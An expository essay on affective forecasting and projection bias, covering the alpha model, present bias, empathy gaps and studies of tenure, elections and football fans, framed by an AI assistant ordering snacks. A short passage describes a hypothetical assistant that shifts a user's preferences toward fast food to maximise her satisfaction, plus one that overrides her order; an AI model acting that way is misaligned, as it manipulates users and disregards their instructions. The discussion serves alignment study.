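# Affective forecasting, projection bias and the gap between stated and later preferences

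## Stated intentions, later preferences and the ways they come apart

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. People rely on it whenever they choose something that will affect them later, such as a holiday, a house or medical treatment. Psychologists and economists have studied these predictions since the early 1990s, and much of their work concerns systematic errors. People overestimate how much an event will affect them, and they expect their later tastes to resemble their present ones. They can therefore ask for one thing and want another by the time it arrives. This is a practical problem for anyone who carries out another person's instructions, including the designers of AI assistants that deliver results some time after the request.

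At half past four on a Tuesday, an office worker who has eaten nothing since noon asks her AI assistant to order a chocolate bar for the following Tuesday. She knows it will arrive at half past one, when she will have just come back from lunch. A week later, she is full and would rather have an apple. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) used the same timetable in a field experiment. They offered employees of Amsterdam firms a free snack one week ahead, and varied whether people were hungry when they chose and whether they would be hungry when they ate.

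### Three vantage points

We can ask what the office worker wants at three times. Her *query-time intention* is what she says she wants when she gives the instruction or answers the assistant's question, in this case the chocolate bar. Her *outcome-time preference* is what she wants while living with the result, and at half past one she wants an apple. Her *retrospective evaluation* is her judgement of the choice after she knows how it turned out, say on Tuesday evening.

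The evening judgement often matches the outcome-time preference ("I should have asked for fruit"), but it need not. Suppose she eats the bar without much appetite, a meeting then runs until eight, and on the way home she is glad of the extra calories. Her retrospective evaluation now matches what she asked for a week earlier, not what she wanted at half past one. Her evaluation can also depend on how somebody made the choice, as well as on how the food tasted. Suppose the assistant guesses that she will be full and sends an apple instead of the bar. She is pleased with it at half past one, but by the evening she has noticed that the assistant ignored her instruction, and she minds.

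Retrospective evaluation is also a flawed standard because she received only one of the snacks. To compare them, she has to guess again, this time about how much she would have enjoyed the other one.

Researchers differ on which of these vantage points should guide the order. Read and van Leeuwen write that the relevant preferences are the ones that will prevail when the consequences occur. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat as an open question whether an AI system should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences.

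### Five causes of disagreement

At least five different histories could explain why she asked for a bar and now wants an apple, so an assistant can infer very little from the change alone.

She may have mispredicted her feelings. At half past four she expected the chocolate to brighten a dull afternoon. When it arrives, she likes chocolate as much as she ever did, but it lifts her mood for only a few minutes. She would rather have had the apple than such a brief lift. Psychologists call this *impact bias*, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

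She may instead have underestimated a change in her tastes. She knew that lunch would blunt her appetite but allowed too little for it. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes this as a general pattern, *projection bias*, in which people foresee the direction of a change in their tastes but underestimate its size. In the paper's model, the predicted value of a thing lies between its true later value and its value to the person now. Everyday examples in the paper include people who plan a summer holiday in the cold of winter and pick somewhere too hot, and diners who order too much at the start of a meal. Tastes can also change more slowly. The paper lists habit, mood, social influence, maturation and changes of environment as causes, and notes that a person who has never smoked has to predict desires that only smoking will give her.

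These two errors overlap. Over long periods people get used to new circumstances, a process called *adaptation*, and Loewenstein and colleagues count the failure to foresee it as projection bias. A psychologist might call the same failure impact bias. For the snack, the distinction is clear enough. Either her liking for chocolate held steady and she expected too much from it, or lunch changed her liking and she expected too little change.

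A third possibility is that she learns something new about the world. On Monday the caterer might change the recipe so that the bar contains hazelnuts, to which she is allergic, or there might be cake at one o'clock for a colleague's birthday. In either case, she predicted her own reactions well, given what she knew at the time.

Her values may have changed. During the week she reads about dairy farming and decides to give up milk, including milk chocolate. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and that they can come from outside forces, from within or from no specific catalyst. People also change their values on purpose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better. A change in values is hard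 to distinguish from a change in information here, since she also learned facts about dairy farming. On one traditional view in philosophy, every apparent change in fundamental preferences is really a change in information. The distinction is still useful because a person's values can keep changing after she has learned every relevant fact.

The last possibility is that the assistant itself changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained this assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. It soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she ends up content. When she made the original request, Alice might have been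 horrified by that outcome. An objective has an *influence incentive* when the best way to score well on it includes changing the person's preferences. An assistant scored on the office worker's contentment at half past one has such an incentive to change her tastes throughout the week.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

The psychology of misprediction concerns people who wrongly forecast their feelings or underestimate how much their tastes will change. In both cases, the office worker was already mistaken at half past four, and someone with good data about people and snacks could in principle have told her so then. If the recipe changes, her answer was still sound given the evidence she had. If she gives up dairy, she made no error at either time. If the assistant persuaded her to change her mind, the assistant or the people who set its objective are at fault.

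| Cause | What would help | Where that help runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast of feeling | Reports of how she, or people like her, felt after similar choices | She may differ from the people in the data |
| Underestimated change of taste | Asking her after a lunch, or letting her change the order on the day | Many decisions allow no second choice |
| New facts | Telling her the fact and asking again | The fact may come to light too late |
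| Change of values | Letting her revise the order, if the new values should govern it | Somebody must first decide whether they should |
| Influence by the assistant | A different objective for the assistant | Asking her again only collects the answer the influence produced |

A remedy for one cause of the gap between stated and later preferences can be useless or harmful when the cause is different. Telling the hungry office worker that she will have had lunch by half past one helps little, because she already knows this but gives it too little weight. Asking her again on the day corrects for hunger. But if the assistant has spent the week praising chocolate, we would count a preference it helped create as evidence that it served her well.

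Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. An AI system can aim at a person's *informed* preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more or had thought harder. This handles preference change that comes from learning or reasoning, but it gives no guidance when her informed preferences change, because her later values are not better informed than her earlier ones. An assistant with good data can reasonably argue that it is giving her what she was trying to get when it overrules a choice she makes while hungry, but not when it keeps sending milk chocolate because most people who give up dairy go back to it.

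Impatience can also produce a reversal that is easy to mistake for a forecasting error. Read and van Leeuwen distinguish it from the *hot-cold empathy gap*, in which people who are calm misjudge what they will want in a state of strong drive such as hunger, or the reverse. In their example, a virtuous good yields 25 units of benefit in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, while a tempting good yields 100 in each. Suppose a person values any benefit that is not immediate at half its full amount. If consumption starts now, the virtuous good is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she chooses the tempting one. If both are delayed by one period, she halves all the benefits, so the virtuous good is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the tempting one 0.5 × 200 = 100, and she chooses the virtuous one.

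The preference in that calculation reverses even though every forecast is correct. This person orders the apple a week ahead and wants the chocolate when the time comes, the reverse of what happened to the office worker. She may foresee the change and ask for protection against it, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse later requests. Letting people change their order on the day is a sensible remedy for the hungry chooser, but it would remove the protection this person asked for.

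### Predicted, decision and experienced utility

Economists use the word "utility" for how much an outcome is worth to someone, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) showed in *Back to Bentham?* that the word covers several things that can differ. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what the person chooses. *Experienced utility* is the pleasure or displeasure of the outcome itself, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the term in the eighteenth century. *Predicted utility* is the person's belief about their future experienced utility. At half past four, the office worker's predicted utility for the bar is high, and her order shows that its decision utility is high too. Its experienced utility is whatever she feels as she eats it the following Tuesday.

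Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock that makes him gasp in pain when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices give the two toasters equal decision utility, although his experience of them differs sharply. Kahneman and colleagues use the example to challenge a standard argument for ignoring experienced utility in economics, which holds that rational people choose whatever they will enjoy most, so their choices already contain all the necessary information. That argument works only if people predict their enjoyment correctly.

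Experienced utility is a narrower idea than outcome-time preference. At half past one the office worker might expect more pleasure from the bar and still want the apple, for the sake of her health or because she promised her daughter. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has made pleasure and pain a relevant criterion, and they say that this does not cover all human outcomes. They also distinguish *remembered utility*, a person's later report of how good or bad an episode was. This differs from retrospective evaluation, which concerns the decision to order the snack. She could remember the chocolate fondly and still think it was unwise to order it.

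### Intent alignment and the limits of asking

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf an AI system acts. A system can have more than one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for itself, the operators who build products on its models and the end users. The office worker is her assistant's only principal.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed in 2018 that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this *intent alignment*, and restated the definition under that name on the podcast AXRP in 2021. The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, not how much it knows. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its operator likes them, when she prefers oranges, still counts as aligned. Christiano expected an aligned system to try to find out what its operator wants,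 and to decide when to ask her by weighing how important the matter is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

He also warned that "what H wants" was an even more problematic expression than "trying". The office worker shows one reason why, since the definition does not specify when H wants it. An assistant fits the definition whether it orders the bar, which she wants as of half past four, or the apple, which she will want a week later. Some critics objected in 2018 that the definition treats helping people understand their own values as a matter of competence rather than alignment, which may make it look less urgent. Forecasting errors are an example, since even a well-meaning system can serve a principal who has mispredicted her own preferences.

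Asking her more carefully does not remove the error. If the assistant replies "Are you sure?", she is just as hungry when she answers as she was when she placed the order. Three confirmations would make the assistant more confident about what she wanted when she ordered, but would give it no new information about what she will want at half past one next Tuesday. Studying her purchases has the same problem, because a purchase reveals decision utility, which already reflects her forecast.

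*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly, also depends on what people say at a particular moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as estimating a user's reward function from a dataset of stated preferences, then training the system to optimise that estimate. Like most alignment methods, it assumes that preferences don't change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is reasonable when a system deals with people over short periods, and for many requests it surely is. Someone who reads a translation a minute after asking for it has had no time to change their preferences. The assumption becomes riskier the longer the interval between the answer and its consequences, and the more the person's condition will change in between.

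Waiting to ask until the outcome arrives would avoid relying on a forecast she made while hungry, but it would give the assistant a week in which to influence her answer. Waiting is also often impossible. If the caterer closes its orders on Monday, the assistant has to act before anyone can know what she will want on Tuesday. It must then rely on either the forecast she made while hungry or one it has computed from data about her and people like her.

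## Theories of why people mispredict what they will want

An assistant that has to place the office worker's order before Tuesday could correct the worker's forecast if it knew the direction and size of the error. The projection bias model of Loewenstein and colleagues gives both in one equation. Psychologists have instead proposed theories of how people think when they forecast, and these allow for some errors that the equation rules out.

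### The α model

The model starts from *state-dependent utility*, written u(c, s), which is the value a person gets from an experience c while in state s. The experience can be anything that affects her well-being at the time, such as a snack, street noise or life on dialysis. The state is any condition that changes her taste for the experience, such as hunger, mood or habit.

The person is now in state s′ and wants to know what c will be worth to her later, in state s. Her prediction is ũ(c, s | s′). The tilde marks a predicted value, and the part after the bar is the state she is in when she makes the prediction. The model sets

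ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The first term contains the true later value and the second contains the value to her now. α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes her tastes will not change.

Suppose the chocolate bar is worth 10 to the office worker when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while an apple is worth 5 either way. She is hungry now and will be full when the order arrives. If α is 0.5, she predicts that the bar will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. She predicts 5 for the apple whatever α is, because its value doesn't depend on her hunger. So she orders the bar, which is worth only 2 to her when it arrives, when the apple would have been worth 5.

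If α is 0.3, she predicts a value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 for the bar and orders the apple. Her prediction is still more than twice the true value, but the error is too small to change her order. In general, she predicts 2 + 8α for the bar, which reaches 5 at α = 0.375.

The equation has the same form as an expected value, which makes the bias hard to spot. An unbiased person who thought she had an even chance of missing lunch on Tuesday would also value the bar at 6. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that a person with projection bias obeys the usual axioms of rational choice in any single decision. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare people who face the same choice in different states, as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks, or compare people's plans with what they later do.

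Some forecasting errors do not affect plans. In a 2002 working paper version of their article, Loewenstein and colleagues proved that projection bias cannot make a person abandon a plan if the difference in value between any two options is the same in every state. If lunch did not change the office worker's appetite but put her in a good mood that added 4 to the value of every snack, she would mispredict her mood but still order the right snack. Hunger does change the difference in value, because the bar is worth 5 more than the other snack when she is hungry and 3 less when she is full.

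The working paper applies this to a student who takes up smoking and plans to quit at graduation. If she underestimates the damage to her health but correctly predicts her craving, she will quit on schedule, although starting may have been a mistake. If she underestimates the craving, she may no longer want to quit when she graduates.

### Overbuying

The model's first main consequence concerns durable goods, such as a tent. The tent's value to its buyer on day t, μₜ, varies randomly around an average of μ̄, and she learns each day's value that morning. The tent gives D days of use, starting the day after she buys it. Its price, P, is the value of whatever else she could have bought with the money. For simplicity, she gives future days the same weight as the present.

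Since she cannot use the tent on the day of purchase, how she feels about camping that day should be irrelevant. On average the tent will bring her

Dμ̄ − P

With projection bias, she predicts the value of each later day as a mixture of the average and today's value, (1 − α)μ̄ + αμₜ. Over D days this comes to

Dμ̄ + αD(μₜ − μ̄) − P

The middle term is her error, which is positive on days when camping appeals to her more than usual and negative on days when it appeals less. So if she has only one chance to buy, she may err in either direction.

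With repeated chances to buy, the errors no longer balance out. A buyer without bias values the tent the same on every visit, so she either buys it on the first day or never does. A buyer with projection bias values it differently on each visit, and she buys the first time her estimate reaches the price. Suppose the tent is worth 1 on an average day, lasts 100 days and costs 120, so buying it loses her 20. With α at 0.5, she will still buy it on any day when its value to her is at least 1.4, since 100 + 50 × 0.4 = 120. If one day in ten is that good, she has about a 96% chance of buying the tent within thirty visits.

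If the price is 80 instead, the tent is worth buying, but she will refuse it on days when its value to her is below 0.6. If one day in ten is that bad, the chance that she refuses it on both of her first two visits is only 1%. She can correct a mistaken refusal on her next visit, but she cannot undo a mistaken purchase. Someone with this bias therefore ends up buying some things she should not, in addition to everything she should.

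A right to return the tent probably removes less of the problem than buyers expect, because of the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people also fail to foresee this change, and so buy with a false sense that they can easily undo the purchase. The working paper adds that many goods lose some of their appeal as the novelty wears off, and that a buyer who underestimates this will overvalue them even on an average day.

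### Plans that drift

The second consequence concerns saving. In this part of the model, the state is a person's *habit stock*, roughly the level of spending she is used to. It moves towards her recent spending according to

sₜ = (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁ + γcₜ₋₁

where c is spending and γ, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which habits form. Her utility in each period is v(cₜ − sₜ). She enjoys spending more than she is used to, and each extra pound adds less than the one before. She has a fixed sum to spread over her life, and there is no interest or discounting.

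When a person spends heavily early in life, she raises the standard against which she measures later spending, so a given amount brings her less enjoyment. Each extra pound also becomes more valuable to her later, when she has fewer left. A person who foresaw both effects, and who did not begin life with expensive habits, would start with low spending and increase it over time. A person with projection bias underestimates both effects, so she plans to spend too much early and too little late. In the extreme case of α = 1, she plans to spend the same amount in every period.

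She then departs even from this plan. In period 1 she judged all her later spending partly by her habit at the time, s₁. By period 2 her habit has grown to s₂, and she judges partly by that instead. An extra pound spent in either period 2 or period 3 therefore looks more valuable to her than it did in period 1.

Which of the two gains more depends on the shape of v. In the utility functions that economists commonly use, the value of an extra pound falls steeply at low levels of spending and more gently at high ones (formally, v‴ > 0). She had planned to spend less in period 2 than in period 3, so the growth of her habit raises the value of an extra pound more in period 2. She therefore moves money from period 3 to period 2 and saves less than she intended. Loewenstein and colleagues prove this for three periods and conjecture that it holds for more.

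In an example from the 2002 working paper, a woman with α = 1 will live for 60 years, earns $1,000 each year she works and values her leisure after retirement. At first she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. After one year she is used to spending $450, so she plans to work for 29 years and spend $484 a year. A year later she plans to work for 30 years and spend $501. She ends up working for all 60 years, although she never planned to. Each revision seemed sensible to her because she expected the higher spending to keep feeling like a luxury.

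The example is deliberately extreme. It also assumes that people get used to spending but never to leisure, so Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of drawing strong conclusions about how hard people work.

### What the model leaves out

The equation gives no prediction until someone specifies how the person's tastes actually change. This requirement is hard for an assistant to meet, because it would need to know how much the office worker values the bar both when she is hungry and when she is full before it could correct her forecast. There is also no reason to expect an α estimated from snacks to apply to tents.

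Loewenstein and colleagues admit the second problem. With a single α for all states, a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine must be equally bad at predicting what she would want if she were thirsty and if she were addicted. Their working paper allows a separate α for each kind of state, but this works only if the states' effects on utility add up. It also gives a looser definition without α, in which a prediction must lie between the present value and the true later value, and must move further from the truth as the two states grow further apart. They think the second condition is natural but know of no evidence that directly implies it.

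Even the looser definition requires people to predict the direction of change correctly, and they may not do so for noise. People tend to predict that they will get used to a noise, but some studies have found that they become more irritated by it. Suppose a resident rates the noise from a new road at −5 today and will rate it at −7 in a year, but expects to rate it at −3. No α between 0 and 1 can produce that prediction, because any such α gives a value between −5 and −7.

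The model also assumes that people are unaware of their error as they make it. They may still know about the general tendency, as the advice never to shop on an empty stomach suggests. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a version of the model with such "sophisticated" people but do not develop it. In practice, people could limit the damage with personal rules, such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer.

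### How it differs from present bias

*Present bias*, or giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, caused the reversal in the earlier example of virtuous and tempting goods. Like projection bias, it can make people abandon their plans, and either bias could plausibly explain some behaviour, such as saving less than intended. In the snack data, however, the effects of the two biases can be distinguished.

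In the original order, a hungry person chooses a snack a week ahead and will be full when it arrives. If she is present-biased but forecasts accurately, she halves the value of both snacks because both are a week away. She compares 1 for the bar with 2.5 for the apple and orders the apple. On the day, she compares 2 with 5 and still wants the apple. A person with projection bias and an α of 0.5 orders the bar but wants the apple on the day.

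The opposite result occurs if she is equally hungry at both times and the bar also does harm of 7 to her health, which she feels later. The bar is then worth 3 overall and the apple 5. The present-biased person orders the apple a week ahead, by 2.5 to 1.5. On the day, the bar's pleasure is immediate but the harm is not, so she compares 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 with 5 and wants the bar. Projection bias has no effect because her state is the same at both times, so the two terms of the equation are equal and she predicts correctly.

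| Case | Present bias (later effects halved) | Projection bias (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when ordering, full on delivery | Orders the apple, wants the apple | Orders the bar, wants the apple |
| Hungry both times, bar costs 7 later | Orders the apple, wants the bar | Orders the apple, wants the apple |

People can have both projection bias and present bias. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two in data on saving. Projection bias leads people to save less than they planned while their wealth is rising, and more than they planned while it is falling. Someone with present bias who does not anticipate it should save too little in both cases.

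They also think projection bias explains impulsive purchases of durable goods better than present bias does. Present bias explains well why someone eats too many crisps, because the pleasure is immediate and the harm comes later. But most of the benefit of a tent comes later, so if the buyer feels the price today, present bias should make her less inclined to buy it.

### Forecasting by simulation

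The α model describes the size of an error but not how people come to make it. Gilbert and Wilson (2007) offer an account of that process in *Prospection*, a review article in *Science*. They write that all animals can predict how pleasant or unpleasant an event will be if they have experienced it before, and that people can also do this for events they have never experienced, by simulating them. A person imagines the event, has a feeling in response, and takes that feeling as her forecast. At half past four, the office worker pictures herself unwrapping the chocolate, notices how good the idea feels and concludes that she will enjoy it next Tuesday.

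Bownds's (2007) blog post *Prospection* quotes the article's explanation of when simulating an event is a reliable way to predict one's feelings about it. A person's feelings while forecasting depend on the simulation and her current context, and her later feelings will depend on the event and her context at that time. So the forecast will be accurate if the simulation affects her as the event will, and if the two contexts affect her in the same way.

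Hunger breaks the second condition. The office worker can't easily tell how much of her pleasure comes from the imagined chocolate and how much from her empty stomach, so her hunger influences her forecast. The α model describes this pattern, and the simulation account offers an explanation. Loewenstein and colleagues suggested in their working paper that people may instead start from their present tastes and adjust too little for the change, as they do in other judgements where they start from a convenient number. Either process gives a forecast between the present value and the later one, so the position of the forecast cannot show which process produced it.

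If either explanation is right, putting someone into the right state should reduce the error more than teaching her about it. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment on the endowment effect that fits this. Buyers' agents made offers for a mug that someone else owned, and they bid too low because they underestimated how attached the owner was to it. Feedback over five rounds improved their bids, but when the experimenters switched to a new object, the agents started too low again. Giving the agents a mug of their own beforehand reduced the error substantially.

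The other condition, that the simulation should affect her as the event will, can fail even when her state does not change. People remember unusual instances best, and Gilbert and Wilson argue that this makes simulations unrepresentative. If the office worker thinks of chocolate, she may remember the bar she ate at the top of a mountain in the rain. She might then predict that next week's bar will be worth 12 on the scale above. The equation cannot produce that forecast, because it gives only values between 2 and 10, whatever the value of α. She could make the same mistake even if she were going to be just as hungry next Tuesday, in which case the equation implies no error.

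*Focalism* is another failure of the simulation. People think about the predicted event and neglect everything else that will fill their lives. If the office worker is hoping for a promotion, she imagines the new title and the congratulations, but not the commute, her son's homework or the broken boiler. These will take up most of her attention in the months after the promotion and will feel much the same whether she gets it or not. Because she leaves them out, she overestimates how strongly she will react to the promotion, so focalism leads to impact bias.

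*Immune neglect* is the failure to foresee how well one will cope with and reinterpret bad events. For example, someone who is turned down for a promotion may convince herself within a month that the job would have meant working for a difficult manager. But when she imagines the refusal in advance, she pictures only the afternoon she hears about it and not how she will cope afterward, so she expects to feel as bad for the following year as she would that afternoon.

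Immune neglect fits into the α model fairly easily. Loewenstein and colleagues, in a 2000 version of their paper, describe it as underestimating one's own ability to adapt to unfavourable events. If the state s is how far a person has got used to a setback, then someone who expects to adapt less than they will has an α above 0. The psychological theory is more specific, because it describes coping with bad events and so gives no reason for people to overestimate how long they will enjoy a promotion. The α model predicts that error too, because people also get used to good things.

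Focalism fits less well because it can occur without any change in a person's tastes. It competes with projection bias as an explanation for some findings, such as healthy people's low estimates of life with a serious illness. In the 2003 paper, Loewenstein and colleagues cite a test of the two explanations. Prompting healthy people to think about adaptation could bring their estimates closer to patients' own reports. Prompting them to think about the rest of a patient's life should have helped if focalism were the cause, but it lowered their estimates further. This result is evidence against focalism as the explanation for those estimates, but it has little bearing on the promotion.

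### Hot-cold empathy gaps

Loewenstein wrote about the hot-cold empathy gap in the 1990s, before the α model. The "hot" states include pain, fear, craving and sexual arousal, as well as hunger. People who are calm underestimate how much these states will affect what they do. For example, a couple who are sure they will be careful may leave contraceptives at home. People in a hot state also act as if it will last. Loewenstein and colleagues give the examples of someone who buys a car because the dealer got him excited and people who marry in the heat of passion.

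The same person can both underestimate and overestimate her future desires. When a smoker's craving is low, she underestimates how strong it will be next week, so she makes a painful attempt to quit that fails when the craving returns. When her craving is high, she expects it to stay high and sees no point in trying to quit.

The α model reproduces both halves of this pattern and extends them to slow changes that involve no strong drive, such as getting used to a higher income. Unlike the idea of an empathy gap, it also requires the two errors to be the same size. The predicted value minus the true value is α[u(c, s′) − u(c, s)], so swapping the two states changes the error's sign but not its size. With α at 0.5, the hungry office worker overestimates the value of the bar by 4, and if she were full and ordering for a hungry afternoon, she would underestimate it by 4. But people might be much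 better at imagining hunger when full than at imagining fullness when hungry, and Loewenstein and colleagues concede that their simple equation cannot represent such people.

Counting bad choices can be a misleading way to look for this asymmetry. When the office worker is full and orders for a hungry afternoon, she predicts 10 − 8α for the bar, which stays above the apple's 5 until α reaches 0.625. At α = 0.5 she predicts 6 and correctly orders the bar. When she is hungry and orders for after lunch, the same α leads her to the wrong choice. Judged by her orders alone, she would seem to forecast badly only when she is hungry, although her error is 4 in both cases. To find out whether the gap is wider in one direction, an experimenter has to measure how much people value each option in each state as well as which one they pick.

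## Studies that compare predicted feelings with later reports

Psychologists test how well people predict their feelings by asking them how happy they will be after an event, then comparing their answers with how happy people say they are afterwards, on the same scale. Predicting a larger rise or fall than is later reported is called the impact bias. Some researchers question the same people both times. Others compare predictions from people who are waiting for an event with reports from people who have already been through it. The second method is quicker, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

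Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues published six studies comparing predicted feelings with later reports in 1998. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) extended the method to football fans. Both papers use an older name, *durability bias*, for overestimating how long a feeling will last.

### Tenure, elections and break-ups

An assistant professor at an American university eventually either gets tenure, which is a permanent post, or has to leave. Gilbert's team asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at points up to ten years after getting or being denied tenure. The team also asked 67 former assistant professors, 47 who had won tenure and 20 who had not, how happy they were now.

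For the first five years, the forecasters expected to average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. People whose tenure decision came within the past five years reported averages of 5.24 with tenure and 4.71 without it. The forecasters expected a difference of about two and a half points, but the reported difference was about half a point. Forecasts for years six to ten were close to what people reported.

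Only seven people in the sample had been refused tenure in the past five years. They were significantly happier than the forecasters expected to be after a refusal, but seven people are too few to show that refusal had no lasting effect. Selection is also a problem, because the professors who most dreaded refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it, which would leave a refused group who minded less.

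One study of voters compared forecasts and later reports from the same people. In 1994, researchers questioned 57 people leaving a polling station in the election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but they reported 5.33. Their rating of the winner, George W. Bush, also rose from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7 before he took office, although they had not expected their opinion of him to change.

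In a third study, students who had never been through a romantic break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, but students whose relationship had ended within the past two months reported 5.42. Single students forecast almost exactly how happy people in new relationships were (5.79 against 5.91). Across the three studies, people clearly overestimated the effect of bad events but overestimated the effect of good ones little or not at all. Immune neglect predicts this difference, since people have no reason to explain away good news. Gilbert's team acknowledged, however, that the bad events may simply have been more powerful than the good ones.

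### A test of immune neglect

To isolate immune neglect, the team staged job rejections, some easier to explain away than others. Women at the University of Texas applied for a small job that paid $25 for giving opinions on products. They answered a list of questions into a microphone, believing that business students were listening next door. In the unfair version, one student could reject them alone, and the questions had little to do with the job. In the fair version, three students had to agree independently that an applicant was unsuitable, and the questions looked relevant. Everyone then received a rejection letter.

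Half the women predicted how they would feel right after being rejected and ten minutes later. The figures below are changes from their happiness on arrival, on a ten-point scale.

| | Forecast, straight after | Reported, straight after | Forecast, ten minutes later | Reported, ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair decision | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |
| Unfair decision | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

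The forecasts were almost the same for both kinds of rejection. But ten minutes after the letter, the women who could blame an unfair judge were back to normal, while the others were still unhappy. The women who made no forecasts showed a similar pattern, so making a forecast did not itself change how the women felt.

The overestimate in this experiment is large and clear, but the evidence for immune neglect is weaker. It comes from planned comparisons between pairs of averages, and the overall analysis did not find that fairness affected reports significantly more than it affected forecasts. Each group also had only about twenty women.

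### Football fans

Wilson and colleagues tested for focalism among students who followed their university's football team. They expected fans who first thought about the rest of their week to make more moderate forecasts.

In the first study, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss. Before predicting, about half of them filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on things like classes, meals and friends. These fans expected to think about the game less in the following days than the other fans did, and expected the result to affect their happiness less.

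A second study measured how much fans thought about football. On the Mondays and Tuesdays after games, some of the study's 263 fans listed what they had thought about that day. Only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game. They were also no happier after wins than after losses.

The third study followed 27 University of Virginia fans through a single game, which their team won. Fans who had not completed the diary expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but reported being 0.14 below it. Fans who had completed the diary expected a rise of only 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

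The evidence that the diary improved accuracy is modest because the study included so few fans. The standard test of whether the diary narrowed the gap was not significant (p = 0.10), although a test designed around the predicted pattern was. The diary group also happened to start out happier (7.46 against 6.71), which left it less room on the scale to predict a rise. The first study had a larger sample and gives better evidence that the diary moderates forecasts, but it did not measure how those fans later felt.

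### Which feeling did people forecast?

Suppose a colleague asks the office worker to imagine winning her promotion, and then asks how happy she will be, in general, a month later. She may think the question is how happy she will be about the promotion. A month after she wins it, the colleague asks how happy she is these days, without mentioning the promotion, and she thinks of her commute and her boiler. Her two answers could differ even if both were accurate.

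Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that people inflate the impact bias when they misunderstand a question about their lives in general. They distinguish this misunderstanding from focalism, in which a person understands the question but still expects one event, such as a promotion, to dominate her life. A person who misunderstands the question may accurately predict something that the researcher did not measure.

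Their first study concerned the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Some predicted their happiness in general, and others their happiness about his victory. The analysis covered 394 students with a preferred candidate. The wording made almost no difference to the forecasts. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, while supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

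The results depended heavily on the wording of the later question. One to three days after Obama won, students asked about their general happiness showed the usual bias, and McCain's supporters were much less unhappy than they had forecast. When asked how they felt about Obama's election, McCain's supporters reported feeling about as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

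Levine and colleagues asked 200 other students a similar forecasting question and then asked what they thought it meant. Of those who had read the general version, 75% said it meant how happy they would be when the election result came to mind. With a second, differently worded pair of options, 81% chose this meaning. Students who had misread the question also predicted more happiness than those who had not.

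A study of exam grades then tested a way to correct the misreading. Two weeks before a psychology exam, 181 students forecast their general happiness in the week after learning their grade. Some were first asked how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Among these, students who weren't asked the extra questions had forecast 4.42 and later reported 6.36, while those who were asked had forecast 5.40 and reported 6.03. The extra questions reduced the error by about two thirds, but students who answered them still significantly underestimated their happiness.

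Levine and colleagues note that neither extra question asked students to think about other events in their lives, as Wilson's diary did. This makes focalism a less likely explanation for the improvement but doesn't exclude it. Asking a student whether a grade will affect her overall mood suggests that it might not, which could prompt her to think about everything else that affects her mood.

### The meta-analysis

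Levine and colleagues also combined 156 results from 84 studies with 9,870 participants. Because the studies used different scales, the team converted each result to *Hedges's g*, which is the gap between the average forecast and the average report, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) and reduced slightly for small samples. In the tenure study, for example, forecasters predicted 3.42 and people recently refused tenure reported 4.71, a gap of 1.29. The pooled standard deviation is about 1.48, so g is about 0.85 after the small-sample reduction. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

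Overall, g was 0.55, a medium-sized overestimate. The results varied greatly with what researchers asked after the event and when they asked it.

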